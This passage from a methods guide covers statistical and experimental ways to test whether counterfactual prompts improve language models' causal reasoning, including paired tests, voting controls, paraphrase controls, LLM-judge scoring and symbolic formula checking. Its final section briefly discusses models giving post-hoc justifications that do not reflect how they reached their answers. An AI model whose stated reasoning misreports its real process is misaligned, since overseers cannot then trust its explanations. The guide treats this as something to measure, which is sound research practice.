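- Its answer stays the same when essential information is missing. In the treatment example, if the prompt no longer mentions severity, the model should say that the recovery rates alone can't show whether the treatment helps.
- Its answer changes when the same events appear in a different order, or when an irrelevant word disappears. Each version needs several attempts.
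- Its answer contradicts the causal links that it lists when asked for them separately.
- Its explanation relies on a true but irrelevant detail, or on a fact or figure that the text doesn't support. An invented figure is easier to catch if the prompt requires a quotation for each causal claim.
- It always says that the outcome would have been different. To check this, include a change that shouldn't matter, such as asking whether someone's typing would have improved less if city budget week had been a month later.

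## Testing whether a counterfactual prompt helped

A counterfactual prompt usually changes several things at once. Besides asking "what if", it may supply worked examples, spell out the answer options and make the model write much more. Any of these can raise accuracy, so a fair test compares the prompt with one that makes the same changes but doesn't ask "what if". The test also needs enough questions to tell a real gain from luck.

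### The plain prompt and the paired test

The tester should choose questions with known answers that resemble the ones the model will eventually be asked. A few should be used for drafting the prompts and left out of the final count, because someone who tries ten wordings and reports the best will find a gain even if all ten are equally good. The plain prompt should contain the same facts, answer format and number of worked examples as the counterfactual one, and it should let the model reason before it answers. The tester should then run both prompts on the same questions and compare the results question by question.

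Here is an invented example with 200 questions:

| | Counterfactual prompt right | Counterfactual prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt right | 108 | 12 |
| Plain prompt wrong | 24 | 56 |

The plain prompt gets 120 of 200 questions right (60%) and the counterfactual prompt gets 132 (66%), a gain of 6 points. The counterfactual prompt fixed 24 answers and broke 12. Both prompts had the same result on the other 164 questions, so those questions can't show which prompt is better.

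If the prompts were equally good, each of the 36 changes would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact paired test, also called McNemar's exact test, gives the probability that 36 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 12, in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(36, 24) + C(36, 25) + … + C(36, 36)] / 2³⁶ ≈ 0.07

Here C(36, 24) is the number of ways to choose 24 things out of 36. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 15 tests. Researchers usually require a probability below 1 in 20, so the gain is promising but unproven. A rough 95% interval for the gain is 0 to 12 points.

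The size of the gain alone doesn't determine p. With 14 fixes and 2 breaks, the gain would also be 6 points, but p would be about 0.004. With 400 questions and the same proportions as in the table, p would be below 0.01.

Testing several prompts at once requires a stricter significance threshold. Under Holm's method, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest must be below 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on. With five counterfactual prompts, the smallest p-value would need to be below 0.01.

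### Matching the computation

If the counterfactual prompt makes the model write six times as much, the plain prompt should get six attempts, with the answer chosen by vote. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) shows how to do this precisely. It tested seven prompting methods on three small Qwen2.5 models, using 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks.

For each question, Mirzaei first generated 16 ordinary chains of thought, then drew random groups of one or more and took the most common answer in each group as its vote. This showed how accuracy rises with the number of tokens. Mirzaei then compared each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens. In Self-Refine, for example, the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. With the smallest model, this took 1,784 tokens per school-level problem, about as many as six ordinary chains. Self-Refine got 72.0%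 of the problems right, and the equivalent vote got 78.3%.

These are the results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters, on competition maths:

| Method | Tokens per question | Accuracy (%) | Vote at about the same cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 543 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| Self-Refine | 2,627 | 66.7 | 73.0 |
| Three rounds of reflecting and retrying | 3,206 | 63.3 | 73.5 |
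| Model picks the best of its eight answers | 4,335 | 71.3 | 73.7 |

Picking the best of eight answers scores 4.6 points higher than one chain of thought, but 2.4 points lower than a vote that uses the same amount of compute. The 2.4-point difference could be due to chance.

Across all 36 comparisons, no method was significantly better than voting and ten were significantly worse. In all ten, the model criticised, redid or chose among its own answers. Self-Refine had exactly the same accuracy as one chain of thought in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, although it generated about five or six times as much text.

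Another of Mirzaei's comparisons is relevant to Thought Experiments, which also has the model choose among its own outputs. Mirzaei compared letting the model pick one of eight answers with taking the most common of the same eight. Taking the most common answer was 5.3 to 17.3 points better for the two smaller models, but only 1.3 to 2 points better for the largest, a difference that could be due to chance.

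The experiment tested no counterfactual prompts and covered only small models and maths. With 150 questions, it could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 5 or 6 points, so a method could still have a small advantage. But the procedure works for any prompt with short answers, so it could be used to test whether double counterfactual consistency beats a vote among a dozen direct answers.

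A good test also checks that the model performs the extra steps. In the Reflexion method, the model retries only if it judges its answer wrong. The smallest model Mirzaei tested judged every answer correct, so it never retried. A prompt that lets the model decide whether to ask a "what if" question could fail in the same way.

### When voting is a weak control

Voting can make the plain prompt less accurate, as it did for direct answers in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. It is therefore safer to try both a vote and a single answer on the drafting questions and use whichever does better.

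Voting can also fail when a question has several valid answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of a model's samples are valid but split evenly among four answers, while the other 40% all give the same wrong answer. Each valid answer gets 15% of the votes, so the wrong one wins, and taking more samples makes this more certain.

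On questions about causal graphs, such as which variables a researcher could adjust for to measure an effect, 576 sets of eight samples included a valid answer. In 226 of those sets, a wrong answer was more common than any other.

Their alternative is CALVER, a program that checks each sampled answer against the causal graph and picks the first one with the highest score. It chose a valid answer 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting and three other selection methods. This test favours CALVER because the program and the answer key apply the same rule to the same graph. But CALVER still beat voting, 50.9% to 33.3%, when the model had to work out the graph from a story and the grading used the true graph.

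The simplest solution for a prompt comparison is to ask for all the valid answers, as in the programs with a hidden r. If that isn't practical, another option is to use the same checker to choose among the samples from both prompts.

### Scoring factual and counterfactual questions together

A prompt can improve a model's answers about what would have happened but worsen its answers about what did happen. Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore score the two answers together in *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*.

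One puzzle is about a party. Anna needs at least 4 candies to be happy, and Bill needs at least 6. Dave is happy if he gets 10 or more, or if Anna and Bill are both happy. Suppose Anna gets 5, Bill gets 7 and Dave gets 3. Dave is happy because Anna and Bill both are. He would not have been happy if Anna hadn't been, so her happiness was necessary for his. A model that gets either fact wrong will misjudge this relationship.

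Separate scores for factual and counterfactual questions can hide cases where a model gets only one of the two right. For example, two models could be tested on 100 cases, each with one question of each kind, and both could score 80% on the factual questions and 80% on the counterfactual ones. If the first model gets both questions wrong in the same 20 cases, it gets both right in the other 80. If the second model's factual and counterfactual mistakes never fall in the same case, it gets both right in only 60.

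Hüyük and colleagues distinguish four relationships, depending on what actually happened:

| | The effect occurred | The effect did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| The cause occurred | Necessity: would the effect have failed without the cause? | Absent necessity: would the effect have occurred without the cause? |
| The cause did not occur | Absent sufficiency: would the cause have prevented the effect? | Sufficiency: would the cause have produced the effect? |

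Each case has one of three labels for each relationship, depending on whether the relationship holds, doesn't hold, or doesn't apply. A relationship's inconsistency rate is the share of cases where the label implied by the model's two answers is wrong. For necessity, this is P(N̂ ≠ N), where N is the correct label and N̂ is the label implied by the model's answers. The average inconsistency rate is the mean of the rates for the four relationships.

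This average is hard to interpret. A wrong factual answer puts the case in the wrong cell of the table, so it counts as an error in two of the four rates, even if the counterfactual answer is right. A wrong counterfactual answer counts once, and only if the factual answer is right. The average therefore can't exceed 50%, and the two imaginary models score 10% and 15%. For comparing prompts, the share of cases with both answers right is simpler, and the exact paired test works on it directly. The four-way table can then show which kind of case produces the errors.

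When Hüyük and colleagues trained a small model, Phi-3 Mini, on only factual or only counterfactual questions about the party, it made fewer errors on the type it was trained on but was no better at judging sufficiency. On three more realistic problems, such as choosing breast cancer treatments, training on both types roughly halved the average inconsistency by their measures. But when they tested the models on a different effect of the same cause, inconsistency was 14 to 80% higher than before training. A prompt with worked examples could have the same weakness, so the test should include causal relationships that the examples don't cover.

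These measures require causes and effects that are either present or absent. For other questions, a tester can still use pairs, such as interventional twins or similar questions with opposite answers, and give credit only when the model answers both questions correctly.

### Rewording as a control

Some answers change whenever the wording does. Yang and colleagues argue in *Compared to What?* that this undermines many perturbation tests, because every edit is a "compound treatment". Changing "he" to "she" in a patient description changes both the patient's gender and the wording, and either could cause a change in the model's answer. They therefore compare the edit's effect with that of a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens.

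To continue the invented example, suppose a tester changes a causally relevant detail in each of the 200 questions, such as whether a fever fell before or after the first dose of a drug. This flips 28 answers, or 14%. Rewording the questions without changing their meaning flips 20, or 10%. Only the 4-point difference might be due to the causal detail. If 12 answers flip both times, then 16 flip only after the causal change and 8 only after the rewording. The exact paired test gives a p of about 0.15, so there is no clear evidence that the model responds to the causal detail.

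If the counterfactual change should reverse every answer, the tester should count how many of the new answers are right. Flipping only 14% of them would then be a very poor result, no matter how many flip when the prompt is merely reworded.

The paraphrase has to change as much text as the edit does. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in some patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%.

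They then re-examined 100 patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that models are sensitive to gender and style. They made four kinds of edit, asked two Llama models three questions about each patient's care, and measured the changes in five ways. Only 5 of the 120 comparisons with a paraphrase were significant, and all 5 involved colourful language and the smaller model. Changing or removing the patient's gender had no significant effect.

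Asking the same question repeatedly is a weaker control than paraphrasing it, because repetition measures how much answers vary by chance but not how much they vary with wording. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did. In 12 of those 14, the edit had no significant effect when compared with a paraphrase.

These results don't prove that the models ignore gender, because the set is small and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes real effects harder to detect. On the medical exam questions described earlier, a 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, a small but significant difference.

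### Measuring the size and direction of a change

Counting flips misses smaller changes. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still yes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence registers the change by comparing the whole set of probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities are identical, 1 if they don't overlap, and about 0.02 here. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this measure detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. It requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

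Neither measure shows the direction of a change. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether 4,472 short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing the gender from male to female consistently lowered the odds of "professor", by enough to turn a 50% chance into 38%.

Another test in the same paper covered 70 decisions, such as whether to approve a request, and varied the person's race, gender or age in 14 ways. None of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase, although describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00 in the larger model, enough to turn an even chance into 73%. The significance tests compared the size of the shifts without regard to direction. Averaging the shifts with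 their direction included tends to cancel the random effects of paraphrasing but not a consistent bias, so these tests could have missed a real one.

Comparing how many wrong answers the counterfactual prompt fixes with how many right answers it breaks shows whether it makes the answers more accurate. It is still useful to test two or three wordings of both the plain and the counterfactual prompt, to see whether the gain holds across them. If rewording the plain prompt also gains 5 points, a 6-point gain from the counterfactual prompt is weak evidence that asking "what if" helped.

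### Scoring open-ended answers

Open counterfactual questions, such as what the world would be like without smartphones, have no answer key, so the tester has to judge the explanation. WhatIfBench, a set of 220 such questions by Wang and colleagues, has two scores for this.

For the process score, GPT-5.4 divides each answer into short claims and draws a graph of the links between them. For example, "Without smartphones, people would keep buying paper maps, so map publishers would survive" contains two claims and one causal link. GPT-5.4 then judges whether the answer's text clearly supports each causal link, with instructions to reject any link it doubts. The process score is the percentage of links that pass.

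For the coverage score, each question has its own list of requirements, such as keeping to the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and acknowledging uncertainty. GPT-5.4 scores the answer from 1 to 10 on each requirement.

The last two columns of the table show how often each of two faults occurred in weak answers, meaning those with a final score (the average of the two scores) below 60. An answer can have both faults.

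| Model | Process | Coverage | Final | Causal gap (% of weak answers) | Premise drift (% of weak answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 | 49.3 | 14.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 | 60.6 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 | 61.9 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 | 70.3 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 | 59.9 | 38.8 |
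| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 | 66.5 | 38.6 |

The most common fault for every model was a causal gap, which is an unsupported link or a missing step. Wang and colleagues assigned the fault labels partly from the scores, so the labels are not independent evidence of what went wrong. The labels also describe only each model's weak answers, not all 220.

The process score measures what the text supports, not what is true. If an answer clearly states that losing smartphones would make people drink more coffee and that this would raise the price of tea, both links can pass. Testing whether the links are true requires checking them against other sources.

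Three people checked the graphs and accepted 89 to 92% of the links, so roughly one link in ten may be the program's mistake. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with human scores, compared with 0.94 between humans. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the six models kept the same ranking and their final scores changed by at most 1.57 points. Answers that merely restated the question received almost no credit, averaging 6.04.

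This is good enough for comparing prompts, provided the same judge scores both sets of answers without knowing which prompt produced them. Since the scores aren't just right or wrong, a bootstrap can replace the exact paired test. It draws 220 questions at random from the original 220, allowing repeats, and calculates the average gain. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these averages form a 95% interval for the gain. The small gains from CausalCoT and CoIn would be easier to interpret with such intervals.

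### Checking a causal formula

When the model writes a formula, a program can check it more strictly than another language model can. In the treatment example, severity affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. One model might write P(recovery | do(treatment), severity) and another P(recovery | treatment, severity). These are equal if severity is the only common cause, because then only the treatment's effect links treatment with recovery among equally ill patients. If severity is removed from both formulas, they are no longer equal, since recovery is 65% if everyone gets the treatment but 50% among those who actually got it.

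*Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a program for recognising such equivalences. It uses the do-calculus, Pearl's three rules for when a causal graph allows dropping an observation, replacing an intervention with an observation, or dropping an intervention. The program applies these and the ordinary rules of probability one at a time, looking for a chain of up to 20 steps that connects the model's formula with the correct one.

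The table shows the percentage of formulas that each method accepted on CLadder questions:

| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

Exact matching can undercount correct formulas by as much as 36 points. The language model judge has a worse problem, which is that it rejects formulas that match the answer key. GPT-4o accepted only 66% of the formulas from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct although 88% matched the key, so it must have rejected at least a quarter of the matching ones.

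DoVerifier can also find possible errors without an answer key. When He and colleagues sent these errors back to the models and asked them to try again, accuracy rose by 3 to 20 points. They acknowledge that some of the gain may come from asking twice. A second attempt without the feedback would test this.

The program can only show that a formula is correct for a given graph, and the model may have drawn the graph wrongly. It also has no notation for strict counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who recovered would have recovered without the treatment. Those are still better checked by putting the inferred hidden value back into the actual case, as with the caterer's fee.

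### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

A correct answer with a sound explanation doesn't prove that the explanation produced the answer, because the model may have used a shortcut and then written a justification that fits. A higher score doesn't prove it either. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites a rise from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K when a model votes among 40 samples, and notes that such research measured accuracy but didn't examine the quality of the reasoning.

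To test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer, some researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes, as Yang and colleagues describe. Others plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Two of these hint studies, from 2023 and 2025, have titles stating that models "don't always say what they think". Both methods are perturbation tests, so they need a rewording control too.

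Suppose that, for the caterer's bill, the model writes that the service fee is 50 cents a tray and gives the correct total of $648.78 for eleven trays. A tester can change the fee in the model's reasoning to 70 cents, delete everything after that point and let the model continue. If it now answers $650.98, it is using the fee in its written reasoning. If it still answers $648.78, it may have corrected the fee, which should be visible in the new text. Otherwise it probably got the total another way, perhaps by scaling up the old bill. As a control, the tester can reword the same sentence but leave the fee at 50 cents, and the total should stay the same.
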